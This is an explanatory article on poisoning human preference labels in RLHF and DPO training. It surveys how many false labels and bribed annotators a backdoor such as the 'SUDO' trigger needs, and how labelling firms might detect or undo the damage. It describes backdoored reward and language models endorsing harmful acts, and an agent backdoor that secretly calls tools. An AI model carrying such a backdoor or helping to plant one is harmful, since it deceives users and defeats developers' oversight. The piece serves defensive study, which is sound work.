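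An upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average but had no clear effect on comments. A downvote lowered post scores by 5% and comment scores by 37%, so Reddit users followed negative votes instead of correcting them. These averages are unstable because a few posts score far higher than the rest, but the differences between posts were clear once the researchers set aside the top 1%. The two experiments are good evidence that a planted vote can sway later voters, but only weak evidence of how strongly, or in which direction, it would sway them on any other site.

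Ratings also spread by making things more visible. Reddit shows highly rated posts to more people, which brings in more votes. Amazon uses ratings to rank its search results, and sellers who used fake reviews kept their better search position longer than their extra stars. But people learn more about a vacuum cleaner they buy than about a comment they glance at, and the one-star reviews that followed the Amazon campaigns suggest that disappointed buyers push back against inflated ratings.

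Paid annotators normally see only the prompt and the two responses, not other people's choices, so a false label can't influence the next annotator. Because of random assignment, it can't make a response more visible either. Glenski and Weninger describe two earlier studies that suggest these arrangements matter, although neither involved annotators. Wu and Huberman compared a site that showed earlier ratings with one that hid them until the user had voted. Opinions followed regular patterns when ratings were hidden, but when people could see them, opinions either stayed neutral or formed an extreme consensus. Lerman and Hogg found that showing posts in random order produced the least biased ratings, while ranking them by popularity gave very inconsistent results.

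If a shop trained a model on its customers' ratings, a false rating would spread through shared features, as a false label does. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* includes a small example of such a model. The researchers took Amazon ratings of home and kitchen products, paired up customers' comments, and counted the one with the higher rating as the winner. A linear model trained on these pairs picked the winner in about 91.5% of new pairs. A bought five-star rating in that training data would also change the model's scores for similarly worded comments about other products.

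Both kinds of spread can occur in preference data made from public votes, such as the 349,000 Reddit pairs in *Best-of-Venom*. If an early downvote on a reply leads other users to vote it down, their sincere votes can make the pair's label false. A reward model trained on that pair will then score other replies differently.

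## How many false labels, and how many people, does it take?

One false label always changes a reward model, but usually by far too little to notice. In the painkiller example, it lowered the winning chance of a response with a warning from 88% to 87.9%. In public experiments, attackers have needed about 90 false labels to promote a single response, and about 200 to make a reward model prefer harmful responses after a secret word. They needed about 2,100 to pass that preference for harmful responses on to a chatbot through RLHF.

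*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* works out when a single label could be enough, for DPO with a linear model. Imagine that the model already has the weights the attacker wants. Let g be how hard the honest labels pull it away from them (the length of the gradient of the training loss at those weights). If no response's list of features is longer than 1, one flipped label can offset at most 2β of that pull, where β is the constant in DPO's formula. The attacker therefore needs at least this many flips:

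g / (2β)

With β at 0.1 and g at 10, the attacker needs at least 50 flipped labels. One could be enough only if g were 0.2 or less, meaning the attacker wanted a model very close to the one the honest labels would produce.

The researchers also tested their attack methods on real preference data, with 7 false labels among 50 and 10 among 401. They first chose which labels to flip, defined the target as whatever those flips produced, and then checked whether their methods could find the same flips. This tests the search methods, but it doesn't show how many false labels a useful attack would take.

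### The SUDO experiment

The best-known measurement comes from Rando and Tramèr, who planted the "SUDO" backdoor in 2023. They started with about 42,500 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public harmlessness data. Annotators had written prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, then picked the less harmful response in each pair. In a random share of the pairs, Rando and Tramèr added "SUDO" to the end of the prompt and swapped the chosen and rejected responses. They then trained reward models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and tested them on about 2,200 new pairs, with and without "SUDO".

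The table shows how often the reward models gave the safer response the higher score.

| Share of pairs poisoned | Number of pairs | 7B model, no trigger | 7B model, with trigger | 13B model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73% | 73% | 76% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 75% | 43% | 45% |
| 1% | about 425 | 75% | 42% | 42% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74% | 38% | 30% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74% | 28% | 29% |
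| 10% | 4,253 | 74% | 27% | 28% |

The paper's headline result, a drop in accuracy from 75% to 44% at a poison rate of 0.5%, matches the average of the two model sizes. (One sentence in the paper gives the rate as 0.05%, but 212 of 42,500 pairs is 0.5%.) A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so at that rate the reward model scores the harmful response higher slightly more often than the safe one when the prompt contains "SUDO". If a model that is right 73% of the time had all its choices reversed, it would be right 27% of the time. The attack reaches that level at a poison rate of about 5%, and doubling the rate adds almost nothing.

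Without the trigger, the poisoned models' accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the unpoisoned models', so a developer who checked only ordinary prompts would have had little reason to suspect poisoning. Six other triggers, including a single dollar sign, worked about as well. Carefully choosing which pairs to poison made little difference overall. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, poisoning only the most harmful conversations or only prompts about murder worked slightly worse than poisoning at random, and at 3% it worked better.

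Rando and Tramèr then used the poisoned 7B reward models to train language models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They gave each language model 224 harmful prompts, with and without "SUDO", and had a clean reward model score the responses. The backdoor first appeared at a poison rate of 5% and was stronger at 10%.

One prompt asked whether it would be best to run over a person who refuses to move from in front of a car. With "SUDO" added to the prompt, neither language model agreed at a poison rate of 4%. At 5%, the 13B model answered yes, while the 7B model rambled without reaching a decision. At 10%, both answered in favour.

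The paper reports shifts in the scores, not the percentage of prompts on which the backdoor worked, so 5% is roughly where the effect becomes visible. The language models were also poor chatbots. Even the unpoisoned ones answered the question about the car with "Sorry, what?", and the researchers acknowledge that their RLHF process was fragile. A developer with a better process might find a different threshold.

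### Why the second stage resists

Annotators are shown a harmful response to compare with another, but during reinforcement learning the language model has to write a harmful response before the reward model can reward it. Rando and Tramèr's language models had first been fine-tuned on the responses that annotators preferred, so they would rarely write a harmful one. Suppose a model answers each triggered prompt once and gives a harmful answer to one in 50. The reward model could then reward harmful behaviour about four times with 212 triggered prompts and about 43 times with 2,130.

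Those few rewards compete with tens of thousands of ordinary prompts on which the harmless response scores higher. They are also small at low poison rates. Rando and Tramèr found that the gap between the harmful and harmless responses' scores widened as they poisoned more pairs. When the gap is narrow, the gain from a harmful response may not outweigh the penalty for moving the language model away from its starting point.

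Rando and Tramèr suggest another reason, which they did not test. Honest annotators often disagree about which response is less harmful, so RLHF already has to work with noisy labels, and this may help it withstand a few false ones.

A poison rate of 3% was too low in the main experiment, but either of two changes made the attack work at that rate. One was training the language model for two passes through the prompts instead of one, although the backdoor was weaker than at 5% with one pass. The other was limiting the false labels to prompts about murder, but the backdoor then had little effect on other harmful topics. Training the model to be helpful as well as harmless made no difference.

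The developer, not the attacker, decides how long to train. Wang and colleagues also found that more reinforcement learning made their models more vulnerable. A developer who trains for longer than Rando and Tramèr did might therefore be at risk when less than 5% of the labels are false, even if nothing about the annotators has changed.

### Easier targets

Some attacks have needed far fewer false labels because the target was easier. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* promoted one response that a clean 7B reward model had ranked last in a dataset of 30,000 pairs about safety. After the researchers flipped 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, the poisoned reward model scored that response above practically every other.

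This preference largely survived RLHF. The researchers picked a new target at random, which a clean language model chose less than 1% of the time. After they flipped 1% of the labels, the model chose it 93% of the time, and after they flipped 5%, 99%. This doesn't contradict Rando and Tramèr's result, because a model has much less to learn when the target is a single response already in the data than when it must behave harmfully on any prompt. The researchers ran the language-model experiments only once because of the cost, but they repeated their tests with simulated robots five times. In those tests, flipping 10% of the labels succeeded about 90% of the time on one robot and only a little over half the time on two others.

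Their attacker also chose which labels to flip after looking at the data, which annotators can't do if they are assigned pairs at random. An annotator who judges 1% of the 30,000 pairs would see, on average, about one of the 90 flipped pairs. Flipping other pairs might have worked too, because the dataset contains many near-identical responses. Even so, a poison rate of 0.3% doesn't mean that 0.3% of the annotators could have carried out the same attack.

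Wang and colleagues' experiment on longer answers shows how much this choice matters. Their method, RankPoison, works in three steps:

1. It finds the pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter response.
2. It discards pairs in which a clean reward model sees a large difference in safety, so that flipping the remaining labels does little harm to safety.
3. It flips the labels with the biggest difference in length, until it has flipped 5% of the dataset.

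The resulting model gave a longer answer than a clean model to 73% of test prompts, and its average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or parts of words). When the researchers instead flipped 5% at random from the pairs found in the first step, the model gave the longer answer to 57% of prompts. This is a small effect, since two clean models trained separately would probably each give the longer answer about half the time. Random flipping did more damage to safety, raising the share of harmful answers from 7% to 14%, compared with 10% for RankPoison.

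RankPoison changed the reward model only slightly. The model scored the longer response higher in 42% of test pairs before the attack and 50% afterwards. Length is an easy target partly because the honest labels were already close to evenly split on it. Suppose 1,000 labels concern only length and 580 favour the shorter response. An attacker has to flip 80 of those 580 to make the model score both lengths equally. In the earlier example, 880 of 1,000 labels favoured a warning about side effects, so the same result would take 380 flips.

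The attack was harder with the trigger "How". The word appeared in fewer than a quarter of the prompts, so flipping 5% of the whole dataset meant flipping more than a fifth of the labels on those questions. With pairs chosen by RankPoison, the model gave longer answers to 70% of "How" questions, but also to 54% of the others, so the backdoor affected questions without the trigger too. With random flips, it gave longer answers to only 46% of "How" questions, so an attacker who couldn't choose the pairs would have gained nothing.

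### Poisoning DPO

DPO has no reward model, so a false label acts directly on the language model. This might make DPO easier to poison, but the results so far are mixed. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (October 2026) tried to make two models speak negatively about AI whenever a prompt concerned it. They poisoned 10% of the training pairs. In each poisoned pair, the chosen response was hostile to AI, and the rejected one gave similar information without the hostility.

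On new prompts about AI, the smaller model (Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters) gave hostile answers 30% of the time, and the larger one (Qwen2.5, 7 billion) did so 7% of the time. Before the attack, each did so 1% of the time. After training, the models had learned the false labels almost perfectly, giving the hostile response a higher probability than the other response in about 99% of the poisoned pairs.

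Wu and colleagues think the cause may be that DPO trains on a comparison between two responses. Training can make the hostile response more likely than the neutral one mostly by making the neutral one less likely. The model may then write a third response instead of the hostile one. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write the example answer itself, and the same team's backdoors through that method worked 82% to 100% of the time at poison rates of 2% to 10%. Those tests used different tasks and mostly smaller models, and the team ran each setting only once, so they don't measure exactly how much harder DPO is to poison.

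Pathmanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment? Maybe More So Than You Think*, found DPO easier to poison than PPO. A harmful backdoor required poisoning at least 4% of the data with PPO but only 0.5% with DPO, where the attacker chose the pairs with the greatest influence on training. *DPOison-VL* (2026) develops a similar idea for models that also process images. The attacker has the target model write responses, builds poisoned pairs from them, and ranks the pairs by how much each would weaken the model's preference for the right response. A bribed annotator can't do any of this, because it requires a copy of the model and control over which pairs enter the data.

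If a poisoner reaches only one stage of training, the next stage may also undo the effect. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning examples produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, but a round of DPO on clean preference labels then deactivated it. Developers therefore have another reason to get their fine-tuning examples and preference labels from different sources.

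### Does the number or the share matter?

For the text on which models first train, the number of poisoned documents an attack needs does not seem to grow in proportion to the dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding poisoned documents meant to make them write gibberish in response to a secret trigger. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

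*SilentCall* (2026) found the same for AI agents, models that can use software tools. The backdoor made the agent use a tool without the user's knowledge. The researchers did 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and it commonly took hold from about 1,000. Its success showed no steady trend with the share of poisoned examples.

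Clean examples still mattered, because they taught the agent to behave normally without the trigger. An attacker who added more poison than there was clean data would expose the backdoor. Near the threshold, success also depended on the random starting point of the training run. Researchers ran some experiments only once, including some on preference labels, so the thresholds they found could shift in repeat runs.

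Nobody appears to have run this test on preference labels. Rando and Tramèr kept the size of the dataset fixed, so 5% always meant 2,130 pairs. They suggest that the rate matters more than the number. Two passes at 3% produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%, even though the language model was trained on more poisoned prompts. This is weak evidence, because the second pass only repeats the same prompts.

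Theory suggests that the number of false labels needed depends on the attacker's target. The pull g in the DPO formula adds up over all the honest labels that bear on the attacker's goal. If the developer collects twice as many labels of the same kind, g and the minimum number of flips both roughly double. In the warnings example, an attacker would have to flip 380 of 1,000 labels or 3,800 of 10,000, which is 38% either way. But honest labels exert no pull on a feature that never appears in them, such as a secret trigger. This agrees with Manoj and Blum's result for spam filters, in which the number of marked emails needed did not depend on the number of ordinary ones.

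So a reward model may well learn a secret trigger from a fixed number of false labels, however large the dataset. It is harder to predict whether the backdoor's survival through reinforcement learning depends on the number of false labels or on their share of the dataset. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the poisoned examples contain the text the attacker wants the model to write. With preference labels, the language model has to find the harmful response itself, and honest prompts may dilute the few rewards it gets for doing so.

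Suppose a developer collects 1 million preference labels. If the attack's success depends on the number of false labels, 2,130 should be enough, which is about 21 working days for one person who judges 100 pairs a day. If it depends on their share of the dataset, the attacker needs 50,000 false labels, or 500 working days.

### From labels to people

Bribes go to people, so an attacker cares less about the poison rate than about the number of annotators who have to take part. If all annotators judge the same number of pairs and the colluders can falsify every label they give, the conversion is simple:

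colluders = poison rate × number of annotators

For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that came before ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data. Cox reports that, according to an internal document, OpenAI's projects can now include more than ten thousand contractors. Project Lily is smaller, with hundreds. The table uses 300 for a project of that size and rounds up to whole people.

| Rando and Tramèr's result | Poison rate | Of 40 annotators | Of 300 | Of 10,000 |
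|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model prefers harmful responses after "SUDO" | 0.5% | 1 | 2 | 50 |
| Backdoor on one topic survives RLHF | 3% | 2 | 9 | 300 |
| Backdoor on all topics survives RLHF | 5% | 2 | 15 | 500 |

Rando and Tramèr say that poisoning 5% of the labels may be impractical. If annotators label equal shares, an attacker would need 500 people out of 10,000, which does look impractical, but only two out of 40. At the bribe of $700 per person from the earlier example, the totals are $350,000 and $1,400, and a government could afford either.

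Secrecy is a bigger problem for the attacker than money. Suppose each colluder has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting caught. Two colluders both escape 81% of the time, and 15 all escape about 21% of the time. With 500, the company almost certainly catches someone, and it catches about 50 on average. Catching one colluder might not expose the others if they don't know each other, but it would give the company a reason to look for more.

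People rarely contribute equal amounts of data, however. WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, is one of the few projects for which researchers have published how the work was divided. Its 56 contractors wrote example answers and compared pairs of answers. The top five supplied about half of the data, an average of about 10% each, while the other 51 averaged about 1% each.

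If all 56 contractors had produced the same number of labels, an attacker would need three of them to falsify 5% of the labels. Given how much WebGPT's contractors actually produced, any one of the five most productive could do it alone by falsifying half of their work, but it would take five or six of the others. If 10,000 annotators divided their work in the same way, the attacker would need about 90 of the most productive or about 910 of the rest, compared with 500 if everyone produced the same amount.

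The most productive annotators earn the most, so they would lose more if the company dismissed them. Someone who judges ten times as many pairs at the same pay per pair would need a bribe about ten times as large. Recruiting productive annotators doesn't make each false label cheaper, but it leaves fewer people who could reveal the scheme. Attackers who do the labelling themselves can work longer hours to produce more false labels. A developer can limit how many labels it accepts from each account, but one person could get around the limit by buying other accounts.

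The formula underestimates how many colluders are needed when they can't falsify every label. In Rando and Tramèr's attack they can, because annotators write the prompts and put "SUDO" into each one. But an annotator who wants longer answers can lie only when the shorter response is better. If that happens in half of the pairs, flipping 5% of the labels takes 10% of the workforce, or 1,000 people out of 10,000. For the "How" backdoor, the attacker has to flip more than a fifth of the labels on "How" questions. If questions are assigned at random, that would take more than a fifth of the workforce, or over 2,000 people. Even then, they would only match the effect of random flips, which barely worked.

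Majority voting also raises the number needed. If three annotators judge each pair and the honest ones agree, an attacker needs about 13.5% of all labels, or 1,350 people out of 10,000, to win 5% of the pairs.

### What nobody has tested

No public experiment has poisoned the preference labels of a current commercial model. The largest models in the experiments on preference labels had 13 billion parameters, and most had 7 billion or fewer. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, but we can't conclude much about far larger models from such a narrow range.

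The training was also simpler than a commercial developer's. Rando and Tramèr used a fixed dataset of responses written by other models. A developer that collects new labels as the model improves would show annotators the poisoned model's own responses. If honest annotators saw prompts with the trigger, their labels would counteract the backdoor. If only the attacker saw those prompts, the attacker could use the new round to reinforce it. Rando and Tramèr say only that the attack might behave differently in such a setting.

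A developer may also add other kinds of training after the preference labels, and this later training may weaken an attack. The clean round of DPO deactivated a backdoor, but that backdoor came from example answers, and the model had only 1.7 billion parameters. It isn't clear whether later training would do the same to a backdoor from preference labels in a large model.

None of these experiments involved real annotators or supervisors. A labelling company could run such a test without endangering the public by paying some of its own staff to mislabel pairs for a model that is never released, then counting how many false labels got past the checks, but no company has published one.

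## Can the damage be found and undone?

Fake reviews leave evidence in public. Sherry He and colleagues found them by matching Facebook posts to Amazon pages, and a rival seller or a suspicious shopper could have done the same. Commercial AI developers usually keep their preference labels private, so only their own staff and contractors can look for false ones. Outside researchers can search the datasets that some developers publish. For other models, they can only test the finished model, and its answers don't show which labels produced them.

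But the developer has more time than Amazon. A fake review can bring in sales the day it appears, and Amazon took more than 100 days on average to delete the ones in the study. A false label does no harm until people use a model trained on it. Until then, the developer can examine the labels, test the model and delay the release.

The labelling company can also check an annotator's past labels, and there can be many. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* describes a public safety dataset in which 70 annotators supplied about 330,000 question-answer pairs, or about 4,700 each. Four dishonest annotators could have poisoned nearly 6% of it, but each would have left thousands of items for an investigator to examine.

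These records are useless if they don't reach the people checking the data. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the preference datasets available to researchers often include the time of each label, but not reliably the annotator's ID. Logs of who received which tasks are often missing too. A developer that buys labels from another company would need to ask for both the IDs and the logs.

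### Questions with known answers

The simplest check is to mix in test pairs for which supervisors have already agreed on the better response. Suppose 5% of pairs are tests, and honest annotators fail one test in 20. An honest annotator who judges 1,000 pairs sees 50 tests and fails two or three. Someone who picks at random fails about 25, and someone who reverses a tenth of their choices fails about seven.

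This works well against lazy annotators and protesters who always pick the worst response, but badly against someone with a narrow target. In the earlier example, an annotator who judged 10,000 pairs lied only about the ten that concerned one medicine. Those ten pairs would include an average of 0.5 tests, and a single failure would look like a mistake.

Known-answer questions also need clear answers, so an experienced annotator may learn to recognise them. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* argues that even manual screening can't reliably identify false labels, because a strange choice may be sincere. There seems to be no public measurement of how often known-answer questions catch deliberate lying.

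### Agreement between annotators

A developer can also give the same pair to several annotators and look for anyone who often disagrees with the rest. How well this works depends on how often honest people agree. Suppose two honest annotators agree on a share a of pairs, and one of them starts reversing a share f of their choices at random. On the reversed pairs, the two now agree only where they would have disagreed before, so their overall agreement becomes

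a − f(2a − 1)

*AttuneBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models handle emotional conversations, measured agreement between three annotators who chose between pairs of responses. They agreed 61%, 49% and 63% of the time, an average of 57.6%, while random choices would agree 50% of the time. If one annotator reversed a tenth of their choices, their agreement with a colleague would fall by only 1.5 points, from 57.6% to 56.1%. A supervisor would need about 8,300 pairs judged by both people to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level. At 100 pairs a day, the annotator and the colleague would each need 83 days to judge them. The same test would also wrongly flag seven or eight people in an honest workforce of 300.

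Honest differences between annotators were larger than that drop. One of the three annotators agreed with the others about 62% of the time on average, and another about 55%. An annotator would have to reverse about 44% of their choices to lower their agreement by the same amount as that gap. The pair who agreed least also differed most in age, sex and mental-health history. Three people are far too few to establish a normal range, and tastes probably vary more for emotional conversations than for most subjects.

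Other measurements of agreement are higher. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 randomly chosen items, above the 60% to 75% the paper gives for comparison. If agreement starts at 80%, reversing a tenth of the choices lowers it to 74%, and about 350 shared pairs would be enough to detect the drop. Agreement checks are therefore much more useful on questions with clear answers than on matters of taste.

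Disagreement among annotators makes false labels harder to spot, but an attacker who relies on it needs more people. If each dishonest annotator reverses only 10% of their choices, half the workforce must take part to falsify 5% of the labels. Someone who reverses every choice can falsify as many labels as ten such people, but their agreement rate will fall from 57.6% to 42.4%, which a supervisor could detect with fewer than 100 shared pairs.

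The usual training method doesn't distinguish a lie from a dissenting opinion. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that most reward models are based on the assumption that each label is a random draw from the whole population's preferences. Under that assumption, an unusual choice is information about a minority view.

Agreement checks can't detect an error that everyone makes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who are concerned with stress rather than fraud, suggest that annotators working under the same distressing conditions might all start to favour the same kind of response, and their agreement would then look healthy. They haven't tested this yet. The same argument applies to colluders who make up most of the people judging a pair.

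### Looking for a direction

Statistics on individual annotators are more informative when the developer knows which bias to look for. Suppose honest annotators choose the longer of two responses 42% of the time, and one annotator changes a tenth of their labels to favour longer answers, which raises their share to 52%. After 1,000 labels, that difference is more than six times what chance would normally produce, and the developer can detect it without having anyone else judge the same pairs. Catching the same person by checking their agreement with colleagues would require thousands of shared pairs.

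To find an annotator who favours long responses, the developer has to think to check length. It could just as easily check the annotator's speed instead, or how often they choose the response on the left or favour a particular brand. These measures show only that someone differs from the group. A person who likes detailed answers and a person paid to promote them may have the same numbers.

Developers can also look for false labels by checking the words in the prompts. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, every false label belongs to a prompt containing "SUDO". A developer who ranked words by how often a second annotator reversed the first one's choice would probably find "SUDO" near the top, unless the attacker had used a common phrase instead. This works only if a second annotator labels some of those prompts, which is unlikely if only a small share of the data gets a second label.

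### Tracing behaviour back to labels

Influence functions work in the other direction. Instead of looking for suspicious people, the developer starts from something the reward model does and estimates which labels are responsible. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to preference labels in three steps:

1. Collect a validation set, a small group of pairs with trustworthy labels that show the desired behaviour.
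2. Estimate how the reward model's loss on that set would change if one training label counted slightly more.
3. Repeat this for every training label and inspect those that raise the loss most.

Retraining the model for every label would take far too long, so the second step uses a formula:

influence = −gᵥ · H⁻¹gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss on label i fastest, and gᵥ is the same direction for the loss on the validation set. H describes how the loss on all the training data curves, which accounts for the effect of the other labels. A positive result means the label is making the model worse on the validation set.

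The researchers took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses. In a second test, they flipped 4.17% to favour responses that flattered the user. They then scored the labels and measured how often a randomly chosen flipped label scored higher than a randomly chosen unflipped one. With their method, this happened 80% of the time in the length test and 71% in the flattery test. The other scoring methods they tried reached about 60%, and guessing would give 50%.

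Such a detector would still produce many false alarms when false labels are rare. Suppose a developer used an equally good one on the 42,500 pairs in the SUDO experiment, of which 212 were poisoned. If the scores for honest and poisoned labels followed bell curves of equal width, the developer would have to flag about 5,000 honest labels to catch half of the poisoned ones.

Human reviewers checked the 100 labels that the method ranked most harmful in the original Anthropic data, which had no planted flips. They judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 too close to call. Among 100 randomly chosen labels, 13 were wrong and 18 too close to call. The method clearly finds bad labels, but these were presumably honest mistakes, and you can't tell from a label whether an error was deliberate. The 13% error rate is also well above the 0.5% to 5% poison rates in Rando and Tramèr's main results, so a few deliberate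 errors would be easy to overlook.

The validation set limits what the method can find. Fifty examples were enough when they represented the problem, but using validation pairs from a different dataset lowered the result from 80% to 62%. To find poison that depends on a secret trigger, the developer would need validation prompts containing the trigger, and so would already have to know it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), which also traces bad behaviour to training data, planted its own bad examples because nobody knows which examples in a real dataset are to blame. Such tests measure how well a method finds the kind of poison its inventors chose to plant.

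Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found a real flaw without deciding in advance what to look for. They studied OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, whose training data is public. They ran the model before and after DPO on a sample of real user prompts and recorded how its internal activity differed between the old answer and the new one. They did the same for the chosen and rejected responses in the training pairs, then grouped prompts with training pairs that showed similar differences.

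One group contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO but sometimes answered afterward. The requests often ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". In the matching training pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. These pairs came from an automated process in which another AI model graded the responses, and nobody had planted them.

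Ranking all 378,341 training pairs by their similarity to the bad behaviour cost about $30 in computing time, while an earlier gradient-based method would have cost $320. But finding the flaw depended on ordinary users' prompts bringing it out, and those prompts are unlikely to include an attacker's secret word.

### Searching a reward model for a backdoor

A poisoned reward model looks normal on ordinary prompts, as Rando and Tramèr's experiment showed, so a developer has to search for the trigger. Finding a one-word trigger is feasible. If the model's vocabulary has 32,000 words and parts of words, the developer can add each one to 100 test prompts and check whether the model starts to prefer the worse responses. A large company could easily score the 6.4 million responses this requires. But the backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* used a seven-word phrase, "I need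 an honest answer, no games," and there are more than 10³¹ phrases of that length, too many to try.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines the reward model's internal activity instead. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites this activity as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A small classifier then compares the two responses' features and estimates whether something in the input has reversed the model's preference. The researchers found that reversed preferences were much more clearly separated from the others in these features than in the raw activity.

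The classifier was trained on examples with and without the disturbance, including triggers such as "SUDO". Its success is therefore good evidence that a known backdoor leaves a recognisable trace, but much weaker evidence that a developer could find an unknown one. Suppressing the same features while the reward model is running corrects many of its choices without retraining. This doesn't repair a language model that has already trained on the reward model's scores.

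### Defences that don't need a culprit

Some defences try to reduce the effect of false labels without anyone identifying them. Most come from research on classifiers, and *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* tested several on preference data. One removed pairs whose text looked statistically unusual. Another trained a reward model, deleted the pairs it fitted worst, and trained again. A third, ALIBI, randomised the data to limit the influence of any single label, then corrected for the randomness.

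None of the three had a significant effect on the language-model data, although the attacker had flipped only 0.3% of the labels. One likely reason is that both responses in a flipped pair are ordinary, so the text doesn't stand out. Another is that the dataset contains many near-identical pairs, so false labels reinforce one another and the model fits them well. Deleting the pairs that the model fits worst mostly removes the labels of honest annotators who disagree with the majority.

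ALIBI did better on a model trained on Amazon product ratings. When the attacker flipped 10% of the labels, ALIBI cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promoting a product and about 40% for demoting one. It also helped in two of three simulated robot tasks. A method that partly protects a shop's recommendation system can therefore fail completely on chatbot data.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a defence designed specifically for DPO. In a linear model, flipping a label causes a fixed shift, which is larger when the two responses differ more. The developer can calculate the size of this shift for every pair before training and use it as the pair's score. An attacker can't disguise the score, because it is the same whichever response won. The method, Trim-K, deletes the K pairs with the highest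 scores, where K is the largest number of false labels the developer expects. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

The drawback is that these pairs are also the ones from which the model learns most when the labels are honest. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the scores in descending order, and N the number of pairs. Without any defence, K flips can shift the average training step by at most

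(s₁ + … + s_K) / N

The paper's simplest guarantee for Trim-K, which includes the harm done by deleting honest pairs, is

(s₁ + … + s_K) / N + K·s_(K+1) / N + K·s_(K+1) / (N − K)

The second expression is always at least as large as the first, so the guarantee doesn't prove that trimming beats doing nothing. Yang and colleagues say that their theory doesn't rank the methods, and the case for trimming rests on their experiments. In those experiments, trimming helped most when the attacker had flipped the highest-scoring pairs. An attacker who can see the whole dataset would target those pairs, but an annotator who judges whatever the platform assigns can't choose them. The theory also covers only linear models, and the tests on small neural networks are preliminary.

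### Deleting a review and deleting a label

Deleting a fake review immediately restores a product's plain average, although sales already made remain, and so may any sincere ratings that the inflated score influenced. Deleting a false label doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. The developer can't simply subtract the label's effect either, because every later training step started from weights that the label had already changed.

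With RLHF, the developer has to repair two models. Retraining the reward model on clean labels doesn't change the language model, which has already learned from the old scores, so the developer has to repeat the reinforcement learning too.

### Retraining

Retraining without the false labels is the most reliable remedy if the developer knows which ones they are. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining fails when some of the poison remains unidentified, because the new model learns the trigger again. If a developer facing the 5% attack in the SUDO experiment found 90% of the 2,130 poisoned pairs, 213 would remain. In the experiment, about that many were enough to make the reward model prefer harmful responses but too few for the backdoor to survive RLHF, so an incomplete clean-up could still be worthwhile.

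Xiao and Aranguri measured how retraining affects a real flaw in OLMo 2. They changed the model's preference data in several ways, reran DPO on the 7-billion-parameter model with each changed dataset, and counted harmful answers to 120 prompts that combined a harmful request with a harmless instruction.

| Change to the 378,341 pairs before retraining | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
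| Delete 30,000 pairs at random | 6.7% |
| Delete the 30,000 pairs most similar to the bad behaviour | 2.9% |
| Swap the labels on those 30,000 pairs | 1.7% |
| Delete every pair from the four source models most often to blame | 1.2% to 3.3%, depending on the ranking method |

Deleting the top-ranked pairs cut harmful answers by 63% without reducing the model's scores in mathematics or instruction following. Swapping the labels cut them by 78%, but the mathematics score fell from 72.5% to about 68%. The model had given almost no harmful answers before DPO, so none of the changes fully restored its earlier behaviour, even though the developer's data was completely open.

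Deleting everything from the worst sources worked about as well as picking out individual pairs. The sources were 20 language models that had written the responses, but a developer could do the same with annotators by discarding all the work from a suspect account. The developer wouldn't have to decide which of the account's labels were dishonest, but would lose the honest ones too. An attacker who spread the work over many accounts would lose only part of it.

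### Further safety training

A developer who can't identify the false labels can continue training the model on clean ones. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, doing this with either DPO (the experiment described earlier) or PPO reduced the backdoor to almost nothing in all four models tested, which had up to 8 billion parameters.

The researchers conclude that this training deactivates the backdoor without removing it, because what remains helps a later attacker. On the smallest model, poisoning only the preference pairs, at a rate of 1.5%, made the attack succeed on 92.8% of triggered prompts. Poisoning 1% of the preference pairs and 0.5% of the refusal examples in fine-tuning made it succeed on all of them. When PPO followed fine-tuning, poisoned preference labels had little effect by themselves, but they worked on the larger models that already had the backdoor.

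In a more encouraging result from the same paper, the backdoor didn't return when the researchers put a clean round of DPO between poisoned fine-tuning and a poisoned reward model. A backdoor planted during DPO was harder to remove and persisted into the next stage. The reward model in that test was also poisoned, so it remains unclear whether clean training would have removed the backdoor.

### Machine unlearning

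Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training examples without retraining the model from scratch. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes the ideal as a model equivalent to one retrained without those examples. Much of this research began with privacy law, where a person asks a company to delete their data and the company knows exactly which records to remove. After a poisoning attack, the developer may know only some of the poisoned examples.

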